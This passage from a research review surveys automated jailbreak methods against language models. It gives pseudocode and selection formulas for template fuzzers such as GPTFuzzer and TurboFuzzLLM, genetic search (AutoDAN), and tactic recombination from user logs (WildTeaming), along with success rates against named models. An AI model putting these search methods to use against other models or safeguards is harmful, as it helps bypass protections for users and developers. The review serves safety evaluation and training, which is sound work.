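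The operator types a goal in plain language. The agent then chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers, writes a script that combines them, runs it, and sorts the results by severity. The operator can ask for a different attack without restating the goal, and can overrule a score that looks wrong.

In the case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, a model from Meta's Llama 4 family, with 68 harmful or discriminatory goals. It used TAP, Crescendo and a third method that organises its search as a graph. It ran 674 attacks comprising 7,727 attempts in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85% and say that working time fell from weeks to hours.

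The 85% matches the number of "findings" divided by the number of attacks (573 out of 674). But the same results table lists only 401 attacks as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial, with the other 253 as refusals. At least 152 of the findings must therefore be refusals, which is exactly the number of findings listed as low severity. Counting only full jailbreaks gives a success rate of 59.5%.

Even the lower figure is hard to compare with other results, because it is a share of attacks rather than goals, and the agent made about 11 attempts per attack and 114 per goal. The paper gives success rates of 100%, 100% and 96% for the three attack methods. These can't average to 85%, so they must be shares of something else. With 114 independent attempts, a method that worked only 4% of the time would succeed at least once on 99% of goals. The case study has no control condition, such as sending each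 plain request the same number of times.

Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged them, which adds further doubt about the results. Attacks like TAP use the judge's scores to decide which prompts to develop, so the search can favour prompts whose replies the judge overrates. HarmBench guards against this with a second classifier. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated scorers make mistakes and offer human review as a remedy, but they don't report how often people agreed with the judge in this test.

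Dheekonda and colleagues measured the three hours but not the weeks, because nobody carried out the same assessment by hand. They add that, in their company's experience, a comprehensive assessment takes days. They also compare the agent with an operator who programs every test from a library of attacks, but an expert who types into a chat window has much less to set up. The agent may well save programming time, but that doesn't show that it chooses attacks as well as an expert. They say that they haven't tested this and that doing so would require controlled experiments with experts. For evidence that automation beats manual work, they cite Dreadnode's 2025 competition data.

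### Protecting testers from harmful material

Deng and colleagues cite earlier research finding that long red-teaming sessions can cause distress and psychological harm. How much automation helps depends on what the person still has to read. A suggestion tool may increase exposure. Amplio, for example, gave each participant dozens of new prompts, many of them unpleasant, in under half an hour. With an agent, the operator doesn't have to write the attacks, but somebody still has to check the scores, and Dreadnode's three-hour run produced 232 critical findings. A list sorted by severity also puts the worst replies at the top.

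The PersonaTeaming interviews suggest another way to protect testers. Ten of the 11 practitioners wrote at least one persona based on themselves, and people were more reluctant to push towards harmful content in the first person. "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back," said one. They went further with a fictional character. Deng and colleagues propose that tools let testers switch between the two kinds of persona as the material gets harsher, though they warn that fictional characters may produce prompts less like those of real users. Testers who push harder will also probably see worse replies, so their willingness to go further doesn't necessarily mean they are better protected. One participant said the work felt more like collaborative brainstorming than attacking, but this was after a single short study in which the researchers did not measure distress.

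A workshop at CHI 2026, a major human–computer interaction conference, addressed the same conflict between testing at scale and looking after the testers. In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) proposed work on shared scenario libraries, role prompts for red-teamers, and ways to calibrate automated tests against expert judgement. The outline is a research agenda and contains no results. Calibration also matters for testers' well-being, because the more a team can trust its automated judge, the fewer replies people need to read.

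### Experts with and without help

None of these studies shows how much better an expert performs with the tool than without it. Ziegler and colleagues timed contractors with and without their tool in 2022, but their target was a small classifier. A similar experiment with chat assistants would need to vary the order of the conditions and count distinct weaknesses as well as successful attacks.

Choosing the right control group is harder than it was in 2022 because an expert without a specialised tool can now ask a chatbot for ideas. Fifteen of Amplio's 18 participants already used language models daily or weekly, and most of the 18 preferred the method closest to ordinary prompting. A fair experiment would therefore need a group with an ordinary chatbot as well as a group with no help. Without the chatbot group, researchers might credit the interface with benefits that come from the language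 model alone.

Both user studies lasted about an hour, so the participants were still fresh and new to the tools. One of Amplio's participants said that creativity sometimes dries up after hours of red-teaming. A one-hour study can't show whether suggestions are most valuable at that point or whether testers by then accept them without much thought. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, notes that researchers have not fully examined how experts, automated tools and users work together in the workplace.

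## Searches that start from human-written templates

In a template search, people contribute only finished jailbreak texts, often ones they posted online for fun. Software then rewrites the texts, tries them on a target model, and keeps the versions that work. Red-teaming interfaces, by contrast, need a person to start each test and look at the results. Template search comes from fuzzing, an established way of finding bugs in ordinary software.

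### Fuzzing

Fuzzing, which dates from 1990, tests a program by feeding it large numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. To test a program that opens photographs, a fuzzer starts with a few valid image files, called seeds. It picks one, changes some of its bytes at random, and has the program open the result.

AFL, a popular fuzzer, also tracks which parts of the program's code each file reaches. If an altered file causes a crash or reaches code that no earlier file reached, AFL adds it to the pool of seeds and may alter it again later. Small changes can therefore accumulate until the search reaches code that the original files did not.

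### How GPTFuzzer works

In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied this procedure to jailbreaks, using 77 human-written templates from the internet as seeds. They chose templates that accept any request and converted multi-turn ones into single prompts. In the bookshop example, a seed might be the message about a reading group that has finished a book, with the title left blank.

The search runs as follows when it looks for templates that work on many requests:

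```
pool = human-written templates
while queries remain:
    seed = choose a template from pool
    variant = language model rewrites seed
    for each harmful request:
        reply = target model's answer to variant + request
        judge marks reply as success or failure
    if at least one reply is a success:
        add variant to pool
    update the seed's score with the share of successes
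```

Changing characters at random would turn a template into nonsense, so ChatGPT rewrites it using one of five operations. Yu and colleagues tested each operation alone against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. The "best template" column gives the share of 100 requests on which the most successful template worked. The last column gives the share on which at least one of the five most successful templates worked.

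| Operation | What it might do in the bookshop | Best template | Best five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (human templates) | Leaves the reading-group message as it is | 20% | 47% |
| Shorten | Cuts the message to two sentences | 23% | 49% |
| Rephrase | Gives the same story in other words | 32% | 59% |
| Generate | Writes a similar message about a school class | 37% | 55% |
| Expand | Adds an opening passage about the group | 39% | 65% |
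| Crossover | Merges the message with one from a book reviewer | 47% | 72% |
| All five | Uses a different operation each time | 60% | 87% |

Crossover was the best single operation, and it is the only one that combines two templates. Shortening barely improved on the originals.

The program also needs a rule for choosing the next seed. If it always picks the template with the best record, it may spend the whole budget on one early success. If it picks at random, it wastes queries on hopeless templates. A standard compromise, the upper confidence bound, gives each seed a score:

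score = *r̄* + *c*√(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *r̄* is the seed's average success so far, *N* is the number of rounds completed, *n* is the number of times the program has picked this seed, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for rarely picked seeds, and it shrinks each time the program picks the seed. Suppose that after 100 rounds one seed has an average success of 0.3 over 30 tries and another has 0.1 over four. With *c* = 0.5 the scores are 0.57 and 0.78, so the program picks the second seed. With *c* = 0.1 they are 0.35 and 0.24, so it picks the first.

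GPTFuzzer uses a more elaborate version of this rule that arranges the templates as a family tree, with each variant below the template it came from. The program starts at the top and moves to the highest-scoring child at each level. At every step it has a fixed chance of stopping to mutate the template it has reached, so older templates continue to be used. A success also counts for less the further down the tree it occurs, which makes the program less likely to stay with one family for too long. With this rule, the five best templates together succeeded on 87% of requests, compared with 81% for the plain upper confidence bound and 55% for random choice.

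The judge is a small language model that Yu and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's replies to the seed templates, after labelling 7,700 replies by hand. It agreed with their labels on 96% of held-out replies and took 37 seconds, while GPT-4 agreed on 92% and took almost an hour and a half. The held-out replies answered new requests but came from the same 77 templates and the same target model, so the judge may be less accurate on replies to mutated templates or from other models.

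### How much the seeds matter

The human-written templates worked without automated search against the weaker models of 2023. One template jailbroke GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 99% of requests, and one did equally well against Vicuna, an open model. But all 77 templates together jailbroke Llama 2 on only 54 of the 100 requests, and 47 of them never worked on it.

To test how much the seeds matter, Yu and colleagues varied the starting pool and ran the search on the 46 remaining requests, with up to 500 queries for each. They also ran a larger search over all 100 requests, with a shared limit of 50,000 queries.

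| Starting pool | Resistant requests jailbroken | Average queries | Best five templates in the larger search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The five most successful templates | 46 of 46 | 22 | 96% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 | 90% |
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 87% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 | 93% |

Good seeds matter a lot when the search has a limited budget. When it started from the templates that had failed, the search needed about 16 times as many queries and still failed on more than half of the requests. The advantage of good seeds mostly disappeared in the larger search. There, the failed templates even scored six points higher than the full set, though that gap could easily be chance.

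Templates that never worked can still be useful as seeds. Yu and colleagues suggest that the target model may have learned to refuse those particular texts without learning to refuse the trick behind them. In their example, one template worked on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and failed on the next version, but it worked again once they added new text at the beginning.

The results on Vicuna suggest that a search also needs variety among its seeds. Only one of the 77 templates had failed completely on Vicuna, so the search started from a single seed. The best template it found worked on only about 40% of requests, although Vicuna was one of the easiest targets. Against GPT-3.5, the search started from three failed seeds and found a template that worked on every request. The models differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence at best.

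These figures somewhat overstate the search's success, because the larger run produced about 500 new templates and the reported rates are for the best of them, on the same requests that the program used to pick them. A later test avoids this problem. Yu and colleagues took five templates from a search against three models and tried them on 100 new requests. More than 90% of the requests succeeded with at least one of the templates on Claude 2, and more than 60% did on GPT-4 (both 2023 versions). The five best human templates did worse on every model, as did five rewrites of the best human template made without feedback from the target. The rewrites did about as well as the human templates. Feedback therefore seems to matter more than rewording, though the test included only five rewrites, while the search tried hundreds.

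### AutoDAN and graded feedback

GPTFuzzer's only feedback is whether a reply counts as a success. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a more informative signal. It starts from a single handcrafted prompt in the "Do Anything Now" family, which asks the model to play a character with no restrictions. A language model writes variants of the prompt, which form the first generation of a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection.

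Each prompt gets a score for how likely it makes the target to begin its reply by agreeing:

score = log *P*(agreeing opening | prompt and request)

The best prompts pass unchanged into the next generation. The program picks parents from the rest, favouring high scores, then swaps sentences between them and has a language model revise some of the results. It also scores individual words by averaging the scores of the prompts that contain them, and uses high-scoring words to replace near-synonyms elsewhere.

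This score is useful because it ranks failed prompts. A change that raises the chance of an agreeing opening from one in a million to one in a thousand is progress, even though the target still refuses. GPTFuzzer would discard both versions. But the score requires the probabilities that the target assigns to its words, so an attacker with only black-box access can't calculate it. Liu and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 by reusing prompts they had developed on Llama 2.

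Against Llama 2, the handcrafted prompt alone worked on 2% of requests and AutoDAN worked on 61%. GCG, the search that adds strings of odd characters, worked on 45%. AutoDAN's prompts read like ordinary prose. When Liu and colleagues added a filter that rejects improbable text, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 fell to zero, while AutoDAN's did not change.

They also measured how much the human prompt contributed. A basic version of the algorithm succeeded on 27% of requests when it started from a plain instruction of similar length to answer every question. Starting from the handcrafted prompt raised this to 42% and made the search slightly faster, even though that prompt almost never worked by itself. GPTFuzzer's failed templates were similarly useful as seeds. The remaining gains came from better ways of mutating and recombining the text. Liu and colleagues advise against moving too far from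 the original prompt, since it has already worked somewhere.

AutoDAN writes a new prompt for every request, and each took about 12 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. These prompts are less reusable than GPTFuzzer's templates. When Liu and colleagues tried each prompt on the next 20 requests, the prompts worked 28% of the time against Llama 2.

### Fewer wasted queries in TurboFuzzLLM

Two years later, a team at Amazon Web Services tried to use GPTFuzzer to produce large numbers of jailbreaks for training and testing defences. They found that GPTFuzzer tested every new template on every request, even when the template was plainly useless, and that its templates tended to succeed on the same easy requests (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *TURBOFUZZLLM*).

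Their version abandons any template that fails on the first 10% of requests, and it learns which operation tends to work on the descendants of each human template. They added five operations. Two insert fixed text: one adds rules that exclude the usual wordings of a refusal, and the other adds the beginning of an agreeable answer. A third, called transfer, gives the rewriting model a human template and a successful descendant, with an instruction to make the same kind of changes to a different template.

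They compared the two programs on 200 HarmBench requests with a budget of 4,000 queries, or 20 per request. To keep the comparison fair, they gave GPTFuzzer the same judge and rewriting model, along with several practical improvements, such as dropping a request once a template had succeeded on it.

| Target model | GPTFuzzer success rate | TurboFuzzLLM success rate | GPTFuzzer queries per success | TurboFuzzLLM queries per success |
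| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 100% | 100% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 58% | 100% | 34.8 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 100% | 100% | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 2B (2024) | 36% | 100% | 57.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 28% | 98% | 73.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 34% | 100% | 60.3 | 14.4 |

Goel and colleagues calculate queries per jailbreak by dividing all the queries in a run by the number of requests jailbroken. If a program uses up its query budget, this figure adds no information beyond its success rate. For example, GPTFuzzer used all 4,000 queries on GPT-4o and jailbroke it on 56 requests, which gives about 71 queries per jailbreak. Gemma 7B is a better test of efficiency because both programs finished early, and TurboFuzzLLM needed about half as many queries as GPTFuzzer.

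According to the paper's abstract, attack success rates are at least 95% for leading models. This holds for every model in the table, but in a separate comparison with the same budget, the success rate against the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was only 80%. Jailbreaking that version on every request took about 8,000 queries.

Goel and colleagues then removed their improvements one at a time, with GPT-4o as the target. Without the rule for abandoning bad templates, the success rate fell from 98% to 31%, almost back to GPTFuzzer's level. It fell to 54% without the new operations and to 76% without the new selection rules. Much of the improvement therefore came from using queries more carefully. GPTFuzzer reached 69% when allowed five times as many queries.

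### Papillon starts with an empty pool

A search that needs human templates is likely to fail if developers have trained their models to refuse all the known ones. *Papillon* (2024) describes a fuzzer that begins with no templates. In the first stage, a language model writes a template for each request that either gives the target a role to play or sets the request in a fictional world. The program makes up to ten attempts per request and adds the successful templates to a pool. In the second stage, it retries the requests that failed, and can now also adapt a template from the pool by adding three opening sentences that fit the new request.

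Papillon still relies on human knowledge, though the researchers call this reliance minimal. They wrote familiar human tactics, role-play and fictional settings, into the instructions for the rewriting model. In effect, Papillon replaces human templates with human tactics, which are fewer and harder to block by recognising particular texts. The tactics also account for much of its success. Role-play alone jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 76% of requests, adding fictional settings raised this to 86%, and the expanding operation brought it to 90%.

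With up to 100 queries per request, Papillon succeeded on 80% of requests against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 22% for GPTFuzzer. Against Google's Gemini Pro, Papillon succeeded on 82% and GPTFuzzer on 10%. The two were almost equal on GPT-3.5, at 90% and 88%. Papillon succeeded on 64% of requests against the most recent target, Llama 3.3 from December 2024.

AutoDAN did much worse in these experiments than in its own paper. Liu and colleagues report a 98% success rate against Vicuna, while *Papillon* reports 16% on a slightly different version of the model. *Papillon* used a stricter judge and limited every method to 100 queries per request.

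### Many wordings of the same idea

All of these searches make small changes to templates that people wrote, so they may produce hundreds of working templates without finding a new kind of attack. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTFuzzer's new templates often share expressions or structures with the seeds, and they say that discovering new attack patterns remains "a formidable challenge".

Part of the reason is the feedback. AFL keeps a file that reaches new code even if nothing crashes. GPTFuzzer has no access to the target's internals and keeps only variants that succeed. It therefore discards a variant with a new idea that almost works, but adds another rewording of an old success to the pool. The rule that gives less credit to long chains of variants spreads the search over more of the original seeds, but it doesn't check whether the variants from different seeds differ in any way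 that matters.

Goel and colleagues' experiments provide some indirect evidence that mutation is a poor substitute for human ideas. The rules against refusal wordings came from people's earlier analysis of why safety training fails. A language model that can add text to a template could in principle have come up with similar rules. But when Goel and colleagues removed only the operation that adds these rules, the success rate against GPT-4o dropped from 98% to 69%, and the search did not make up the difference within 4,000 queries.

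The usual measures hide this problem. Goel and colleagues count 38 successful templates against GPT-4o, compared with eight for GPTFuzzer. But a template counts as successful if it works on just one request, even if it closely resembles the others, so the 38 could represent twelve tactics or only two. A more direct test would be to remove every seed that uses a particular tactic, such as role-play, and see whether the search rediscovers it.

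The line between rewording a template and creating a new attack is also unclear. GPTFuzzer's "generate" operation can replace the whole story in a template, and a reader might reasonably call the result a new attack. Searching near the seeds is also useful to a developer who has just trained a model to refuse a known jailbreak, because it can show whether the model refuses the underlying trick or only the exact wording. Such a search finds failures like the GPT-3.5 template that worked again after a small addition, and it does so with little effort.

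Variants can also be useful for training. Goel and colleagues retrained Gemma 7B on 1,171 successful attack prompts paired with safe replies. A new search then succeeded on 26% of requests, down from 100%. But some of the training prompts came from the same 200 requests used in the test, and they don't report checking whether the model also began refusing harmless questions. As with Ziegler and colleagues' filter, the protection may not extend to other kinds of attack.

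### Templates against the models of 2026

Template searches still work on many open models. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) tested GPTFuzzer as a baseline on twelve of them. It reports that GPTFuzzer's best template succeeded on 60.6% of requests and its best five on 84.8%. The paper's own method mutates a different kind of template, the formatting that separates the turns of a conversation.

Leading commercial models resist fixed texts much better. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. He put each request through six fixed transformations, including a "Do Anything Now" role-play, a framing as an encyclopedia article, and several ways of encoding the text. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 (0.17%) worked on Opus 4.8 and 17 (0.04%) on Fable 5. An attempt counted as a success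 only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was one.

TAP, in which an attacker model repeatedly revises its prompts, succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the template percentages, because a TAP attempt is an entire search with many prompts, while a template attempt is a single message. A fairer comparison is by request. Even if every successful template attempt involved a different request, the templates would have jailbroken Opus 4.8 on only about 1% of requests and Fable 5 on 0.2%. TAP's success rates are still much higher, but it also sent more prompts per request.

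*AgentDyn* (2026) reports similar results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Standard injection templates succeeded at most 5% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Attacks that the researchers designed by hand for each scenario did only slightly better, at 5.6% and 3.0%.

Franco did not mutate his templates, so his result only shows how well they work unmodified. In 2023, a fuzzer starting from seeds that had never worked on Llama 2 still found jailbreaks for 21 of the 46 hardest requests, but only after hundreds of queries each. A search against Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 would start with almost no successes. GPTFuzzer gets no information from refusals, so most of its early queries would probably be guesses.

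## Tactics collected from real users and recombined

A template search mostly stays close to the texts it starts from. Another approach is to extract the individual tactics from human jailbreaks and have a language model combine them in new ways. The bookshop tester's message, for example, contains two tactics. She claims her group has finished the book, and she asks for discussion questions instead of the murderer's name. An attacker could reuse either tactic for a different request, or pair it with one from another user.

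*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to thousands of prompts from public chatbot logs. The researchers used their method, WildTeaming, to build WildJailbreak, a safety training dataset.

### Extracting the tactics

Jiang and colleagues started with LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two published collections of users' conversations with language models. Nobody had asked these users to attack a model. The researchers took single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply. They sent each prompt to a model with only light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that produced a harmful reply.

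The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand, including role-play and coded language. Using this list, GPT-4 then went through the whole set, writing down the plain request underneath each prompt, naming every tactic it could find, and defining any new ones. It found 105,438 tactics, or about six per prompt. Many were the same idea in different words, so the researchers grouped tactics whose definitions had similar embeddings into 5,688 groups. Some tactics, such as opening with a content warning or hiding the harm in a joke, had not been systematically documented before.

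The number of groups probably overstates how many distinct tricks people use. GPT-4 was instructed to be exhaustive, and the handmade list already included asking politely and adding demands about style, which people often do without trying to jailbreak anything. The grouping is also rough, since one group about playing a character who breaks rules includes a definition about threatening the model's existence.

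Jiang and colleagues report that the users' prompts contain many more tactics than other sources. They found 162 groups of tactics in 400 prompts written by PAIR and 510 in 666 "Do Anything Now" templates. But the users' collection is larger, so it would naturally contain more groups. Per prompt, the templates contain more than twice as many groups as the users' conversations, though this measure favors smaller collections because repeats build up as a collection grows. Samples of equal size would allow a fairer comparison.

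*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) later gives a different total, using 13,311 tactics from the released data. The two totals are probably counts of different things. To build WildJailbreak, Jiang and colleagues sampled only from the 500 most common groups, but used the different wordings within each group. If the 13,311 tactics are those wordings, each group has about 27 on average. This is an inference, since neither team explains the difference.

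### Combining and filtering

WildTeaming picks several tactics at random and gives their definitions to an attacker model, Mixtral 8x7B, along with a plain harmful request. The model rewrites the request using as many of the tactics as it can. In the main experiments, each attack combined three random tactics with a fixed one, which supplies the beginning of a compliant answer. The researchers included the fixed tactic to make the comparison with PAIR fair, because PAIR relies heavily on it.

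Rewriting a request can change what it asks for or make it harmless. In the bookshop example, the attacker model might write a question about the murderer in a different novel, or one about detective fiction so vague that a full answer would reveal nothing. WildTeaming filters out these failures with a natural language inference model, which checks that the new prompt doesn't contradict the original request, and a classifier, which checks that the prompt is still harmful. If either filter rejects the prompt, the program starts again with new tactics.

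On 41 HarmBench requests, WildTeaming succeeded on 95.1% with or without its two filters, but using both reduced the average number of attempts on the target per success from 3.6 to 2.5. The attacker model still has to write the prompts that the filters discard.

### Measuring the diversity of attacks

The usual success rate gives no credit for finding a second way to jailbreak the same request. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave each method 30 attempts per request and counted how many different attacks succeeded. Their main diversity measure is

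score = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + *S*₃ + *S*₄ + *S*₅) / 5

where *S*ᵢ is the share of requests for which the method found at least *i* different successful attacks. Two attacks count as different if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75, where 1 means identical. A method that finds exactly one attack for every request scores 20%. AutoDAN, the genetic search that starts from a handcrafted prompt, scored between 19.4% and 20.0% on four open models.

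They also measured the average number of attempts needed to find one to five different attacks, the average similarity between successful attacks, and the number of tactic groups that appear in them.

All these measures are imperfect. An embedding represents the whole text, so the same trick inside a new story can count as a different attack. Every WildTeaming attack in the main experiments also shared the fixed tactic. The number of tactic groups can mislead too, because one long template may contain dozens. On the open model Vicuna, AutoDAN's prompts were nearly identical (average similarity 0.97) but contained 36 tactic groups, while PAIR's much more varied prompts contained 27.

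### Results against PAIR and GCG

The main test used 159 HarmBench requests. The first three columns of figures give the ordinary success rate, and the last two give the diversity score.

| Target model | WildTeaming | PAIR | GCG | WildTeaming, diversity | PAIR, diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | 93.1% | 94.3% | 89.9% | 88.1% | 59.5% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 96.9% | 95.0% | 51.6% | 87.8% | 62.1% |
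| Mistral 7B | 95.0% | 95.6% | 85.5% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 98.1% | 97.5% | – | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.5% | 88.7% | – | 65.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 78.6% | – | 60.1% | 44.9% |

WildTeaming was about as good as PAIR at finding one attack and better at finding several. Its diversity scores were higher by between 4.6 points (on GPT-3.5) and 28.6 points (on Vicuna). Its successful attacks also contained more tactic groups on every model, 39 to 61 compared with PAIR's 26 to 30. GCG has no diversity scores because generating 30 attacks would have taken about 15 hours per request. It has no results for the GPT models because it needs access to a model's weights, and theirs aren't public.

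The paper's abstract claims up to 4.6 times more diverse and successful attacks than earlier methods, while Dziri (2024) gives 4.5 in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*, the announcement from the institute that released the data. By the diversity score, WildTeaming's largest advantage is 4.5 times over AutoDAN but only 1.5 times over PAIR. PAIR is also at a disadvantage in this test because it revises a prompt until it succeeds once, whereas WildTeaming draws new tactics for every attempt.

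### How quickly combinations multiply

The number of ways to choose *k* tactics from a collection of *m*, ignoring their order, is *m*! / (*k*!(*m* − *k*)!).

| Size of collection | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 handmade tactics | 595 | 6,545 | 52,360 |
| 5,688 groups | 16 million | 31 billion | 44 trillion |
| 13,311 tactics in the released data | 89 million | 393 billion | 1,300 trillion |

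An attacker can also use each combination with any harmful request. Zymet and colleagues calculate that pairing about 50,000 requests with two tactics each gives over 8 trillion possible instructions for an attacker model. They count each pair of tactics in both orders, so ignoring order would roughly halve the total. In their experiments, 10,000 attempts took 10 to 12 hours. At that speed, trying all 8 trillion would take about a million years.

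Most of these combinations are probably not worth trying, partly because many are near-duplicates. If the 13,311 tactics fall into 500 groups, the 89 million pairs of wordings represent only about 125,000 pairs of ideas.

Tactics also differ greatly in how well they work. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) compares ready-made jailbreaks and finds average success rates across models from 73% for the best to 5% for one that puts the request in Morse code. If one tactic in ten helps against a particular target, 73% of random sets of three contain no helpful tactic, and one set in a thousand contains only helpful ones. Tactics can also conflict, for example if one calls for technical language and another for a children's story.

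Experiments suggest that adding more tactics to an attack has limited benefits. When Jiang and colleagues chose tactics at random, the diversity score on Vicuna rose from 65% with one tactic to 80% with four, then levelled off. The chance of finding at least one attack did not improve. Zymet and colleagues got 2,521 successes in 10,000 attempts on Mistral 7B with one random tactic per attack, and 2,503 with three. The huge number of possible combinations is therefore a poor guide to how many useful attacks the collection can produce.

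### Learning which combinations work

WildTeaming picks tactics at random, regardless of how often they have failed. Adaptive Instruction Composition, by Zymet and colleagues at Capital One, replaces the random choice with a program that learns from earlier attempts. The program uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The bandit has a description of each option, so a success with one combination can raise the estimated reward of similar ones.

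```
for each of 10,000 attempts:
    candidates = 500 random pairings of a request with tactics
    for each candidate:
        estimate = network's prediction of success
        uncertainty = high if few similar candidates have been tried
        score = random number near estimate, spread by uncertainty
    choice = candidate with the highest score
    attack = attacker model's prompt, written from choice
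    reply = target model's answer to attack
    result = 1 if judge finds reply harmful, otherwise 0
    update network with choice and result
    if result is 1: remove choice from future candidates
```

The descriptions are embeddings of the request and tactics, compressed to ten numbers each. The network that reads them has only 2,201 weights when there is one tactic, so it can learn from a few thousand attempts. It draws each score from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's prediction and whose variance is

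σ² = λ **g**ᵀ**U**⁻¹**g**

Here **g** records how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly, and **U** accumulates this information from earlier choices. The variance therefore shrinks for combinations that resemble ones the program has already tried. The constant λ controls how much the program explores.

Suppose candidate A has a predicted success of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the less familiar candidate B has 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20. B will get the higher score about 31% of the time. If more attempts on similar candidates reduce B's standard deviation to 0.05 without changing its prediction, that share falls to 8%.

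The main baseline chose tactics at random, as WildTeaming does, and used the same attacker model, judge and off-topic filter. The researchers tested a cautious version of the program (λ = 1), which explores widely, and an aggressive version (smaller λ), which quickly concentrates on what works. The table gives the share of individual attempts that succeeded when each attack used one tactic.

| Target model | Random choice | Cautious learning | Aggressive learning |
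| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The gain looks smaller when each request is counted only once. Against Llama 3 70B, the aggressive version had five times as many successes as random choice, but they covered only 1.2 times as many requests (1,052 compared with 864). Its attacks were also more alike. The cautious version had fewer successes but covered 1,321 requests, and its attacks were about as varied as the random ones. It may be the better choice for a developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible.

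The program chooses the request as well as the tactic, so it can raise its success rate by finding requests that the target resists poorly, and much of the gain may come from this. As the aggressive version learned, it focused on a narrower range of requests, especially about health, but kept using a wide range of tactics. Zymet and colleagues conclude that the targets seem to resist certain kinds of request more than certain kinds of tactic. GPT-4 wrote the requests for WildJailbreak, although Zymet and colleagues describe them as crowdsourced. Some are barely harmful, such as one in the "financial fraud" group that only asks about a well-known businessman's Bitcoin investments.

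A second experiment fixed the request and let the trained program choose only the tactic. With up to 150 attempts at each of 400 HarmBench requests, the program succeeded on 100% against Mistral 7B and 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. The best competitor, AutoDAN-Turbo, reached 97.6% and 67.2%, while PAIR reached 52.5% and 21.5%. Zymet and colleagues took the competitors' figures from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper instead of rerunning those methods.

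This experiment had no random-choice baseline, so it can't show how much the learning helped. With 150 independent attempts per request, a method with a 1.8% chance of success on each attempt would also reach about 93%. Random choice had already succeeded on 8.8% of attempts against Llama 3 70B, although with different requests and a different judge. The experiment also used the HarmBench classifier both to decide when to stop attacking a request and to score the result, so every extra attempt was another chance for a failed attack to be misclassified as a success.

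There is better evidence that the learning carries over between models. The cautious version of the program, trained only on Mistral 7B, succeeded on 18.4% of attempts against Llama 3 70B, and the aggressive version succeeded on 25.4%. Both rates are at least twice that of random choice. The cautious version also did better than one trained on Llama 3 70B itself, probably because that version's average includes early attempts, when it had learned little. Developers could train the program on a weak model before attacking a strong one.

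But the newest of the three targets dates from 2024. Franco's fixed transformations succeeded against Opus 4.8 only 0.17% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would give the program about 17 successes to learn from.

### Training a model on the recombined attacks

WildJailbreak contains about 262,000 prompts with suitable replies. It includes plain harmful requests, similar requests disguised by WildTeaming, and harmless counterparts to both. The harmless prompts are meant to prevent over-refusal, in which a model rejects a legitimate question because it resembles a dangerous one. For example, a bookshop's over-cautious AI assistant might refuse to discuss a detective novel.

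Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instruction data plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The first three columns of figures show how often attacks succeeded, and the last shows how often the model refused harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Lower is better in every column.

| WildJailbreak data added | Plain harmful requests | "Do Anything Now" templates | WildTeaming attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
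| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

The model trained only on harmful examples best resisted WildTeaming attacks, but it refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes. It had apparently learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. Adding the harmless examples almost eliminated these refusals. The refusal rate for ordinary harmless questions hardly changed, at 8.4% without WildJailbreak and 8.8% with all of it, and the model lost little general ability.

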